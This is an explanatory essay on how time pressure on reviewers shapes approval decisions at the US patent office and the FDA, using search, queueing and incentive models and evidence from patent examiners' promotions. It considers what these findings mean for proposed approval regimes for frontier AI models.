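# Reviewer Workload and Decision Quality in the Approval of AI Models

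## How product approval works and why AI models are now under review

An approval regime is a rule that forbids anyone to sell or release a product until a reviewing body has allowed it. Governments apply such rules to medicines, medical devices and nuclear reactors. Patent offices work in a similar way, although an inventor can sell a product without a patent and the office decides only whether the inventor can exclude competitors. The official who examines an application is called a reviewer, or an examiner at a patent office. Economists have studied how decisions at patent offices and drug regulators change when these officials have too little time for the applications they receive. This is now a practical question for artificial intelligence too, because governments have begun to test the most capable AI models before release, and some legislators want an agency to have the power to refuse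 them.

How workload affects decisions depends a good deal on how the approval regime is designed, and five features matter most. The first is the burden of proof, which determines whether the applicant must show that the product meets the standard or the agency must show that it does not. The second is the default outcome, which is what happens to an application if the reviewer does not make a case either way. A hurried reviewer should land on the default more often than an unhurried one, so a shortage of time can lead to more approvals at one agency and more rejections at another. The third is the deadline, which may be a calendar date or a limit on review hours. The fourth is the source of money, which may be taxation or user fees, which are payments by applicants that fund the agency reviewing them. With fees, it matters whether applicants pay for the review or only if they are approved.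 The fifth is the agency's power to act after approval, because an agency that can withdraw a product loses less from approving it by mistake.

### A patent application, step by step

The US Patent and Trademark Office receives 300,000 to 500,000 applications a year, according to *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014). Each application contains a specification, which describes the invention, and a set of claims, which define the legal rights the applicant wants. Applicants must also disclose any relevant prior art they know of (earlier patents, applications and publications).

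The office routes the application to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who cover one technical field. The unit's supervisor then assigns it to an examiner, usually at random. Supervisors sometimes make non-random assignments, for instance when one examiner has a large backlog (applications received but not yet decided), but not for reasons related to the invention's merit. This later proved very useful to economists because strict and lenient examiners receive much the same mix of cases.

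Under the USPTO's *Patent Examination Process*, a chapter of the office's manual, examiners first work out what the applicant has invented and how far the claims reach, giving the words their broadest reasonable meaning. They then search the prior art themselves and test the claims against every legal requirement. They need the search to judge novelty and obviousness, but not to judge whether patents can cover this kind of thing at all, whether the invention is useful, or whether the applicant has described it fully enough. An invention lacks novelty if a single earlier document already covers it. To reject a claim as obvious, the examiner usually has to find a document that covers part of the invention, find others that supply the rest, and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Frakes and Wasserman single out these obviousness rejections as the most time-consuming.

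The applicant receives the result in a letter called the first office action, which allows or rejects the claims. The examiner usually rejects some of them. The applicant responds by amending the claims or disputing the reasoning, and the examiner then allows the patent or issues a final rejection. Even after a final rejection, the applicant can always start again with a repeat application, as Frakes and Wasserman (2017) explain in *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*. The process may take several years, but an examiner spends only about nineteen hours in total on an application. The office's time allocation, the number of hours it expects a review to take, shrinks as examiners rise in grade.

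By statute, an examiner who finds no ground for refusal must grant the patent. The U.S. Code's *Examination of Application* chapter says the head of the office "shall issue a patent" if the applicant appears entitled to one, and requires the office to give reasons for any rejection. The section on novelty begins "A person shall be entitled to a patent unless", and the treatise chapter *Statutory Basis* traces the office's burden of proof to that phrase. In *In Re Hans Oetiker* (1992), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, said the applicant gets the patent if the examiner cannot make a prima facie case against it, meaning one strong enough to stand unless rebutted. Judge Plager added in a concurrence that an examiner "cannot sit mum" and leave the applicant to guess at a hidden objection. The applicant also wins if the question of obviousness is evenly balanced on the whole record.

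Rejecting an application therefore takes more work than allowing it, because the examiner has to search, find, compare and write up an objection rather than just stop looking. An application nobody has opened stays in the backlog and does not become a patent. Allowance is the default once an examiner must decide and has no objection to write down, and an examiner short of time will be in that position more often.

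Applicants fund the system, mainly through fees they pay after the initial charges. In fiscal year 2016, the office put the average cost of an examination at about $4,200 and charged a large company $1,600. Fees due only if the office grants the patent covered much of the gap. The office can reexamine a patent after granting it, but a competitor who thinks the patent is invalid may face a long and expensive lawsuit.

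### A new drug application, step by step

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, a federal appeals court placed the burden on the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, "to demonstrate its safety and effectiveness".

Much of the drug approval process happens before the company applies for approval. The company tests the compound on animals and sends the agency its data. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, it may begin trials on people 30 days later, and the agency can halt those trials at any time. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, while Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in patients. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that the regulator observes these trials on roughly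 the same schedule as the company. A drug reviewer therefore knows something about the product before the application arrives, whereas a patent examiner usually knows nothing about the invention beforehand.

The company then submits its new drug application, a huge file with the trial reports, the ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. From that point the review goes as follows:

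1. Within 60 days the agency decides whether the file is complete enough to review. Under the regulations in the eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, it may refuse to accept one that plainly lacks required information.
2. By day 74 the company receives a letter with the problems that reviewers have noticed so far and a timetable for the rest.
3. Around the middle of the review, agency staff telephone the company with any significant concerns.
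4. Late in the review the company meets the agency's team, including the official who will sign the decision. For some drugs a committee of outside advisers meets as well.
5. The agency sends an approval letter or a complete response letter, which sets out why it cannot approve the drug as things stand. The company may then discuss what is missing and resubmit.

The statute gives the agency 180 days, or longer if the company agrees. In practice, reviewers work towards a different date, which comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). In return for fees from companies, the agency commits to review times. Congress must renew the arrangement every five years. Each time, the FDA discusses the goals with industry and other interested groups and records them in a commitment letter. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) dates the present ten-month standard to the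 1997 renewal. The current letter, FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, commits the agency to act on 90 percent of standard applications for new molecular entities (broadly, drugs with a new active ingredient) within ten months, and 90 percent of priority applications within six. Both periods start after the 60-day completeness check, so a standard review takes about a year from submission.

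In a standard review, reviewers have roughly seven and a half of the ten months for most of their analysis, because the agency intends to finish its primary and secondary reviews before the late meeting with the company. That meeting comes at least twelve days before the advisory committee meets, which should be at least two months before the goal date. The agency can extend the goal date by three months, once in each cycle, if the company sends in major new material or has failed to list a factory that needs inspection. A draft of the terms for 2028 to 2032 would keep the ten-month and six-month goals, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes for 2028-2032*. It would also let the agency extend a goal date once at its own discretion, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

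If the agency misses its goal date, the drug is not automatically approved, and the company still may not sell it. The agency can meet the goal with a complete response letter as well as with an approval. The statute also requires the agency to refuse a drug if the company has not run adequate safety tests, if there is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, or if there is not "substantial evidence" that it works, which normally means adequate and well-controlled clinical studies. The agency therefore refuses applications when such doubts remain, unlike the patent office, which grants them.

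This default protects well when a company fails to supply evidence, but much less when the company supplies evidence that nobody reads closely. The agency must approve if none of the listed grounds for refusal applies, and a reviewer with little time and a file that looks complete can overlook the one table that shows the danger.

For fiscal year 2027 a company pays $4,600,753 for an application that requires clinical data, and $416,857 a year for each approved product, by the rates in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It owes the application fee on submission, whatever the agency later decides. The annual charges on approved products bring in 80 percent of the fee revenue, as a notice in the Federal Register sets out, which looks a lot like the patent office's reliance on successful applicants. I̶t̶ 

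is a weaker likeness than it seems. The FDA sets its rates each year to reach a planned total, with a base of about $1.5 billion for 2027 according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, so one more approval mostly spreads the same bill over more products. Any financial pressure is more likely to come through the renewals. The agency's authority to collect the fees lapses in September 2027 unless Congress acts, and the companies that pay them help to shape the goals.

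After approving a drug, the FDA can still require further trials and changes to the label. It can also withdraw the approval after notice and a hearing, or suspend it immediately if the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds an imminent hazard to public health.

### False approval and false refusal

A reviewer can make a false approval, which allows a product that fails the legal or safety standard, or a false refusal, which rejects or delays one that meets it. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, classify regulators' errors the same way and also group delay with rejection. For a patient who needs a drug this year, approval in three years may be no better than a refusal.

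Approving a harmful drug is a much easier error to notice than holding back a useful one. A harmful drug injures patients, and doctors, journalists and lawyers can connect the injuries to a specific product. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, even a few deaths from a harmful drug bring FDA staff heavy news coverage and congressional hearings. When a useful drug is held back, patients die of the disease they already had. The essay *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* argues that this difference gives the agency a reason to delay new drugs, and that mistakes about bad drugs tend to be corrected because they cause complaints and investigations.

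Estimates of the hidden losses exist, but they are hard to check. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* cites an estimate that a delay of more than three years in approving misoprostol, a drug for gastric bleeding, led to 8,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. This figure deserves caution because it comes from an advocacy group that opposes much regulation. It also depends on assumptions about who would have taken the drug and survived, and any count of the victims of a false refusal requires similar assumptions. Researchers can count post-market safety problems (withdrawals, serious new warnings and safety alerts after approval) directly from the record, so false approvals are also easier to study.

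This pattern is not universal. In patent review, a false approval is often harder to see than a false rejection. An inventor whose application fails knows it at once and can argue, appeal or file again. An invalid patent harms consumers who pay higher prices and firms that quietly drop a line of research to avoid a lawsuit, and many of them never learn that an examiner made a mistake.

### AI models before release

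Government bodies now test some frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before release. These bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute and a testing centre in the US Commerce Department. They test partly because one model can serve many purposes, including harmful ones, and Carpenter and Ezell also list risks to wider social systems. Carpenter and Ezell define an approval regime as one in which a regulator both requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the developer may proceed, so testing alone does not qualify. Several proposals, some of them for legislation, would add that power. Carpenter and Ezell describe plans that would require a company to have a licence to develop a frontier model, to release it or to run a large data centre.

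## Models of a reviewer who runs short of time

A reviewer of a patent, a drug or an AI model looks for a flaw that may not exist, and at some point has to stop looking. Researchers in several fields have built simple mathematical models of this work. The models differ in how they explain why a shortage of time leads to bad decisions, so their predictions also differ, and researchers can check those predictions against agency records.

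### Searching for a defect

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces the theory of search to a US Navy research group that wanted a better way to find hostile submarines during the Second World War. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out the chance that a ship finds a submarine in a patch of sea with area $A$ if the ship travels a distance $L$ along a random path and spots anything inside a strip of width $W$. *Modeling a Random Search* (Shubert, 1975) derives the result by dividing the path into $n$ short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of $LW/n$, so it has a chance of $LW/(nA)$ of finding the submarine. The chance that every piece misses is $(1 - LW/(nA))^n$, which approaches $e^{-WL/A}$ as the pieces get shorter.

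A searcher moving at a steady speed covers distance in proportion to time, so the chance of still having missed the submarine after $t$ hours is $e^{-kt}$, where $k$ is the rate of detection per hour. A patent examiner's equivalent of the submarine might be an old patent that makes the new invention obvious. More skill or better search tools raise $k$, and a larger literature to search lowers it.

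According to Frakes and Wasserman, the patent office gives a junior examiner (grade GS-7 on the federal pay scale) 45.1 hours to review an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. A senior examiner (GS-14) gets 23.4 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that $k$ is 0.05, so that an examiner finds about 5 percent of the remaining defects in each hour. Suppose also that 40 of every 100 applications are unfit, that each unfit application has one defect, and that examiners never reject a fit application.

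The table gives results per 100 applications. In the last two rows, the default outcome is reversed, so the reviewer must verify that an application is fit before approving it. Verification succeeds at the same hourly rate.

| | 45.1 hours | 23.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a defect | 10% | 31% |
| Approvals, if approval is the default | 64 | 72 |
| Unfit share of those approvals | 6.5% | 17% |
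| Approvals, if refusal is the default | 54 | 41 |
| Fit applications refused or delayed, if refusal is the default | 6 | 19 |

When approval is the default, cutting the hours nearly in half adds only eight approvals, all of them false, which triples the number of false approvals from about four to about twelve. When refusal is the default, the same cut produces no false approvals but triples the number of false refusals or delays. Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), in *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, make the related point that whether a wrongful approval counts as a Type I or a Type II error depends on which decision the agency starts from. Drug review mixes the two cases, because reviewers both verify the evidence and look for hidden dangers.

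For a patent office, the search model predicts that examiners with fewer hours will grant more patents, and that the extra patents will be worse than average. Obviousness rejections, which take the most searching, should also fall more than rejections that need no search. If examiners lost hours and the grant rate (the share of decided applications that end in a patent) stayed the same, they probably had time to spare. If the rate rose but the extra patents were as good as the rest, missed defects could not explain the increase. Frakes and Wasserman set out to test these predictions and found that examiners do grant more patents as their hours shrink.

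Each extra hour of review, however, catches fewer additional unfit applications than the last. In the example, an office that adds one hour to every 23.4-hour review spends about 165 extra hours for each additional unfit application it catches. If its reviews already take 45.1 hours, it spends about 490. The legal scholar Mark Lemley has defended light examination of patents as "rational ignorance", arguing that few patents ever matter commercially. The same reasoning would justify a far longer review of a product that could injure thousands of people.

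De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others. Shubert objected to the assumption that different parts of the ship's path are independent. A real ship cannot jump about the ocean, so one that wanders at random will often cross water it has already searched. In Shubert's one-dimensional version, the chance of detection at first grows with the square root of time instead of in proportion to it. Examiners who keep returning to the same databases and keywords may have a similar problem.

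There is some evidence that the curve describes people. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, analysed how 416 airport screeners judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. An exponential curve, with an allowance for time not spent searching, accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in how a typical screener's correct detections built up over time. Screeners who had used a training program found bombs in 5.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. Because the screeners spent only seconds looking at each image, the study supports the shape of the curve better than it supports any particular value of $k$ for a review of many hours.

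Ghylin and colleagues also point out that inspection curves flatten below perfect detection. More time helps the inspector only up to a point, because the image does not contain enough information to reveal every defect. Suppose that in the patent example 20 percent of defects leave no trace an examiner could find. The unfit share of approvals would then be 23 percent at 23.4 hours, 16 percent at 45.1 hours, and 12 percent with unlimited time. An agency in that position needs better evidence from applicants, because more hours will not help much.

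Tests of AI models can run into this limit when a harmful behaviour is very rare. If one prompt in a million triggers it, a tester who sends 10,000 random prompts will miss it 99 percent of the time, while ten million prompts from users would produce about ten cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this problem by estimating how likely each test prompt is to elicit the behaviour and using those probabilities to forecast how the risk grows with the number of prompts. The forecasts do not cover users who send different kinds of prompts from the testers.

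### Waiting in a queue

So far the reviewer has had a fixed number of hours to read one application. In an agency, those hours depend on how many other applications are waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI output, expresses the constraint as $V \times L \le C$, where $V$ is the number of items to review, $L$ is the hours each item needs, and $C$ is the hours available. When the work needs more hours than are available, either the backlog grows or reviewers spend less time on each item.

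Waits become long well before an agency reaches that limit. The simplest formula in queueing theory is:

$$\text{mean time in the system} = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

The single-server queueing model applies to a single reviewer, or a team that handles one file at a time, when applications arrive at random and some take much longer than others. If an office can review ten applications a month and eight arrive, an application spends an average of half a month there, including the review itself. With 9.5 arrivals a month, it spends two months, so a 19 percent increase in arrivals makes the process four times as long. The average number of applications in the office rises from four to nineteen. With ten or more arrivals a month, the backlog grows without limit.

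This happens because reviewers cannot save idle time for later. In a quiet week they run out of applications, and the unused time is lost. After a busy week they need spare capacity to catch up, and at 9.5 arrivals they have very little.

An office close to its limit is therefore strongly tempted to shorten reviews. Cutting each one by 10 percent raises its capacity from ten to about eleven a month and reduces the time in the system from two months to about 0.6. In the search example, the same cut from 45.1 hours raises the share of missed defects from 10 to 13 percent, which adds about one false approval per 100 applications. Applicants notice the shorter wait immediately, but the extra false approval may go undetected for years.

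*Queue & AI* (2026) models this temptation in people who check the work of AI systems. Reviewers glance at each AI draft and check it properly only if it looks riskier than some threshold. The threshold rises when congestion does more harm, since every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. It falls when an error that gets through would do more harm or when checking is more effective. Reviewers therefore check less when the queue is longer, although more checking would have caught more errors.

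The queue formula predicts that a few extra applications will lengthen waits much more at a busy agency than at one with spare capacity. If waits at a busy agency stay flat while applications surge, something else must have changed. Managers may have hired more people or paid for overtime, or reviewers may be reading less. A stable waiting time is therefore weak evidence that an agency is coping, unless the agency also publishes the hours spent per review. The formula is a simplification, because agencies have many reviewers and give some cases priority, and an office with years of backlog is far from the steady state the formula assumes.

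### What managers count

Managers who want to shorten a queue will naturally count how many applications each reviewer finishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how rewarding such a count can do harm. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. In the case of two tasks, the worker cares only about total effort and so does not mind moving an hour from one task to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Workers on a fixed wage will divide that work as the employer asks, because they have no preference about how to divide it.

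Now the employer adds a bonus for the task it can measure. The worker shifts all effort to that task, because time spent on the other earns nothing. If the job has no value without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus. This holds even if the worker does not mind financial risk, although economists usually give workers' dislike of risk as the reason to limit bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A builder who hurried to earn the bonus would give less attention to detail, which is harder to write into a contract.

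Much the same could happen in review. A patent office can count finished applications and the FDA can count the goal dates it meets, but neither can easily observe a search that a reviewer decided not to run. The multitask model predicts that stronger rewards for finished cases will increase output and reduce unmeasured care, even if reviewers have as much time as before. To test this, an agency could strengthen these rewards and have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of decisions from before and after the change. If they found no more errors in the later decisions than in the earlier ones, the prediction would be wrong for that agency.

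Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for an exception when effort on one task makes the other easier, because a reward for the first can then improve both. A reviewer who handles many similar applications may come to know the earlier inventions well and search better. The model also predicts complete neglect of the unmeasured task only if workers gain nothing from doing it well. Many reviewers take pride in careful work, so a partial shift of attention seems more likely than a total one.

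The model also suggests a remedy besides dropping the count. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the hard-to-measure tasks into another, and offer strong rewards only in the first. A review body could give some staff a quota for checking that files are complete, and have others look for hazards without a quota.

Whole agencies face a similar imbalance. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) observe in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and that legislators can punish it quickly by cutting its resources. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that the main penalty the FDA faces for missing a single deadline is criticism from investors, financial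 analysts and patient groups.

### Deciding when to stop learning

Reputation is central to Carpenter's own theory of drug approval, which he set out mathematically in *Protection without Capture* (2004). The agency learns about a drug as evidence comes in and has to decide when it has learned enough. It can always wait for more evidence, but waiting hurts it politically because patients and companies want the drug now. If it approves a dangerous drug, it loses its reputation for protecting the public, and Carpenter assumes that a later recall does not restore that reputation.

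The drug has an unknown rate of harm, $\mu$. The agency observes the harm that accumulates during testing, which equals $\mu t$ plus random noise. It combines this evidence with its initial belief by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the evidence as it builds up. Its remaining uncertainty, measured as a variance, is:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1/s + t/\sigma^2}$$

Here $s$ is the uncertainty at the start and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the evidence. If one year of evidence carries as much weight as the initial belief, uncertainty falls to half its starting value after one year, a third after two and a quarter after three. As in the search model, the agency learns less from each further year.

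It would seem natural to approve the drug as soon as its estimated harm falls below the benefit of approval. Carpenter shows that the agency should hold out for a lower estimate, because approval gives up the chance to learn more. The agency approves when:

$$\text{estimated harm} \le \text{benefit of approval} - \text{value of waiting}$$

Waiting becomes less valuable as uncertainty falls, so the test gradually becomes easier to pass. Approvals are rare at the start of a review, and some drugs never pass even though the agency never formally rejects them.

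Carpenter uses this rule to predict that drugs will win approval sooner when patients are numerous and well organised, because delay then hurts the agency more. Companies with many past applications should also get faster approvals, since the agency starts out less uncertain about them. Such a company can get faster approvals even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average.

In Carpenter's model, large companies get faster approvals even when the industry does not control its regulator. Economists have often taken such approvals as a sign of that control, which they call capture. A researcher could test the two explanations by comparing large and small companies with the same number of past applications. If large companies still had a big advantage, that would count against Carpenter's account. In earlier work on FDA review times, Carpenter found shorter reviews for drugs treating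 diseases with richer patient organisations and more media coverage, after controlling for many clinical factors. Changes in the party or ideology of Congress and the president made no apparent difference. These findings are consistent with an agency that responds to public attention, but they do not show that reputation is its motive.

Carpenter and Grimmer extend the theory to rare, sudden harms, such as liver failure. If a drug causes such events at a rate of $\lambda$ per year of testing, the chance of seeing none in $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, the same formula as for the chance of missing a submarine. A harm that occurs on average once in two years of testing has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in a one-year trial. Carpenter and Grimmer expect more errors of both kinds when harms are rare, because agencies are more likely to start with a wrong guess about them.

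Carpenter and Grimmer then add a deadline, with a bonus for the agency if it approves in time. The bonus lowers the agency's standard for approval before the deadline and disappears afterwards. Approvals should therefore peak just before the deadline and almost stop just after it, and the drugs approved just before it should include more false approvals. If those drugs turned out to be as safe as drugs approved later, that would count against this account. Carpenter and Grimmer note that deadlines could still do more good than harm if they bring forward enough good drugs.

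In the model, the agency earns its bonus only by approving a drug, but the FDA can also meet a goal date by declining to approve one. A hurried FDA could therefore make more false refusals too, and a test limited to approved drugs would miss them.

A reviewer's decisions also depend on applicants, who produce most of the evidence. Henry and Ottaviani (2014), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model an applicant who decides how long to keep testing and may withhold results. Carpenter and Ting predict that when testing is short, large companies, which can test more cheaply, will have more false approvals, and small companies will have more false refusals. They predict the reverse when testing is long. A researcher who compares error rates between companies therefore has to account for how long each product was tested before blaming the reviewers.

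The theory covers workload itself less fully. An understaffed agency extracts less information from each month of review, which might lengthen the review. Carpenter, citing the economist Avinash Dixit, warns that noisier evidence can also shorten it, because an erratic estimate may cross the approval threshold by luck. Carpenter and Grimmer knew of no model that combined the decision to stop reviewing with a queue of other cases, and they urged caution about their conclusions for that reason. In a queue, each extra week on one drug delays the others, which gives the agency a reason to stop sooner on all of them. Carpenter's basic model has no queue, so a larger caseload should not change how low the estimated harm must be to approve a given drug on given evidence. The model would need a queue to explain any drugs that busy reviewers approve but would have studied further in a quiet year.

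## Natural experiments with patent examiners' hours

Busy examiners may differ from less busy ones in skill, temperament or the kind of invention they review, so comparing the two groups proves little. A better test would compare each examiner's work before and after they lose time for reasons unrelated to the applications. The US patent office unintentionally creates these conditions each time it promotes examiners, because it then expects them to finish the same work in 10 to 15 percent fewer hours. Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment, a study that treats a change outside the subjects' control as if it were an experiment.

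### Following examiners through promotion

Frakes and Wasserman collected the records of 1.4 million applications that inventors filed from March 2001 onwards and that the office had decided by July 2012. They obtained staff rosters through freedom of information requests and matched the applications to about 9,000 examiners, whose grade and years of service they knew. They then estimated an equation of this form:

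$$\text{grant} = \text{examiner effect} + \text{year effect} + \text{grade effect} + \text{error}$$

The examiner effect accounts for anything permanent about an examiner, such as a generous temperament, so the grade effect measures how the same person's decisions change from one grade to the next. Near-random assignment should keep the mix of inventions an examiner reviews much the same after a promotion.

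The table shows the office's time allocation for artificial intelligence and for compound tools, one of its simplest fields. The last two columns show how far the grant rate rises above its GS-7 level across all fields.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate (points) | Rise after allowing for years of service (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
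| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

The office granted 68 percent of applications in the sample, so a rise of 19 points is large. The most conservative estimate, 9 points, comes from the small group of examiners who started at GS-7 and reached GS-14 within the period. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

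A higher grant rate does not by itself show more false approvals, because examiners with less time might be granting good applications that they would have rejected with more time. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time are right on average, and they look for signs that the additional patents are bad.

As the search model predicts, obviousness rejections fell more than other kinds. Their share of all rejections dropped 4.4 points between GS-7 and GS-14, from an average of about 45 percent. Rejections for unpatentable subject matter, which need no search, did not fall. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents listed on each patent, down 4 points from an average of 55 percent. These changes are modest, and the measures are rough because the data show whether an examiner made any obviousness rejection, but not how many claims it covered or how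 easily the applicant overcame it.

Other signs come from the patents themselves. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, so they tend to drop those that are worth little. They were 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight, if the examiner had issued it at GS-14 rather than GS-7. Later patents also cited GS-14 patents less than GS-11 patents, but not less than GS-7 patents. Citations rose between GS-7 and GS-11, perhaps because GS-7 examiners receive slightly more applications from small firms.

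The eight-year renewal figure is too large for the additional patents to explain. If the grant rate rises from about 54 to 73 percent, roughly a quarter of the patents issued at GS-14 are additional ones. Even if owners dropped all of those and renewed all the others, the renewal rate would fall by only 26 points. Something else must have lowered renewals too, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size. Renewal also measures commercial value rather than legal validity, since an obvious invention can still make money.

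### A second opinion from Europe

A more direct check is whether another office, with more time, would have reached the same decision. Frakes and Wasserman (2020) did this for drug patents in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*. The European Patent Office applies much the same legal standards as the American one, but it gives examiners more time and has them work in teams. Drug companies nearly always apply to both. When the two offices disagreed, American grants with European rejections were 3.4 times as common as the reverse.

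A company usually patents a drug's active ingredient first. It then files secondary patents on features such as the dosage or the form of the capsule. Because these expire later, they can keep cheaper generic versions off the market. Secondary applications are harder to examine. The office has long had good tools for searching chemical structures, and the law has fairly clear rules about when a new compound is obvious. An examiner who wants to show that a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious has to search much more widely. If a shortage of time causes mistakes, promotions should increase mistakes more for secondary applications than for those on active ingredients.

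Frakes and Wasserman compared patents that examiners issued in the year before a promotion with those issued in the year after. For secondary patents, the share that the European office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points, from an average of 86 percent. For active-ingredient patents it fell by 2.3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With only 162 active-ingredient patents, the comparison could easily have missed a small effect, but the difference between the two kinds of patent is statistically significant.

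Frakes and Wasserman knew the exact day of each promotion, so they could also follow agreement with European decisions quarter by quarter. Agreement was fairly level in the year before a promotion, dropped at the promotion, stayed low for several quarters and then gradually returned to its old level. This recovery may explain why GS-14 examiners are only about 10 points below GS-11 examiners, three grades down, even though a single promotion cuts agreement by about 10 points. Examiners seem to adapt at least partly to having fewer hours per application, so a study that looked only at the first months after a cut would overstate the lasting damage.

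In February 2010 the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, regardless of grade or field. Its decisions then agreed with Europe's more often on secondary drug patents, while agreement on active-ingredient patents did not change. This evidence is valuable because examiners did not have to be promoted to get the extra time. It is less clean than the promotion study because the whole office changed at once, so anything else that happened in 2010 could have contributed, though the active-ingredient patents serve as a rough comparison group.

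The disagreement with foreign offices extends beyond medicines. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) examined 172,103 American patents in all fields whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The foreign allowance rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners had issued at GS-14 than for those they had issued at GS-7.

### Explanations other than time

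Promotion changes an examiner's supervision as well as their hours. Up to GS-13, a senior colleague must review an examiner's decisions. Partway through GS-13, examiners gain the right to sign their first letters to applicants alone, and at GS-14 they can sign everything alone. They might then grant more patents because nobody checks their decisions, rather than because their hours changed.

About half of the rise in grant rates comes before examiners gain any of these rights. After allowing for years of service, the grant rate has risen by 5.0 of its eventual 10.8 points when an examiner first reaches GS-13. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may quietly relax their oversight earlier than the rules say, but reply that an examiner who was shirking would have no reason to cut back on obviousness rejections in particular. They also note that the grant rate jumps when an examiner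 reaches GS-14 but has fallen by about 7 points after nine years in the grade. For supervision to explain this, supervisors would have to relax suddenly at the promotion and then slowly tighten up again, which seems unlikely.

A related possibility is that examiners work especially carefully to win a promotion and ease off once they have it. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners whose patents fared better in Europe were not promoted noticeably faster, so careful work would have been a poor way to win promotion. They also found signs of a smaller drop in quality when the European office had acted first and its search report might have been available. This second result does little to rule out the promotion explanation, because an existing search report would help both examiners who had eased off and those who were short of time. The contrast between active-ingredient and secondary patents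 has the same limitation. The 2010 reform is the strongest evidence against the promotion explanation, because it gave examiners more hours without changing their rank.

Years of service might matter more than hours. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) studied about 10,000 applications from January 2001 and found that grant rates rose steadily with an examiner's experience. They had no data on grades and mostly compared different examiners at one moment, so the examiners who chose to stay may always have been more generous. Frakes and Wasserman found the same steady rise when they compared examiners this way. When they followed individual examiners over time and separated grade from service, the grant rate rose by about 8 percentage points in the first few years, then fell back to its starting level after 14 years. Long experience seems to make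 examiners better at finding grounds for rejection, but promotion leaves them less time to use those grounds.

The effects of grade and length of service are hardest to separate at the bottom of the scale. Only 16 percent of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, so there are few slowly promoted examiners to compare with those promoted quickly. More than three-quarters of those who reach GS-14 stay there for over a year, which makes the estimates for senior grades more reliable.

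The design also depends on how supervisors assign applications. Righi and Simcoe (2017), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, question whether assignment is random, because examiners within a unit tend to specialise in particular subjects. This would distort the results if senior examiners received subjects in which more applications deserve a patent. Frakes and Wasserman accept that examiners specialise but argue that assignment is still unrelated to an application's merit. They repeated the drug study using only units that appear to assign applications by serial number, and the results were almost identical. They also used features of each application, such as the number and length of its claims, to predict whether Europe would allow it. The predictions were about the same for examiners at every grade.

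DeGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu suggest a more favorable explanation: senior examiners grant more patents because they negotiate more efficiently. A senior examiner who sees how to narrow an overly broad claim can agree on new wording with the applicant and allow the patent, while a junior examiner might reject the application and wait for a response. Many of the additional patents would then be valid. The European results cannot rule this out, because the European office judges its own version of the claims. An application that needed narrowing in the United States may well fail in Europe if nobody narrows it there.

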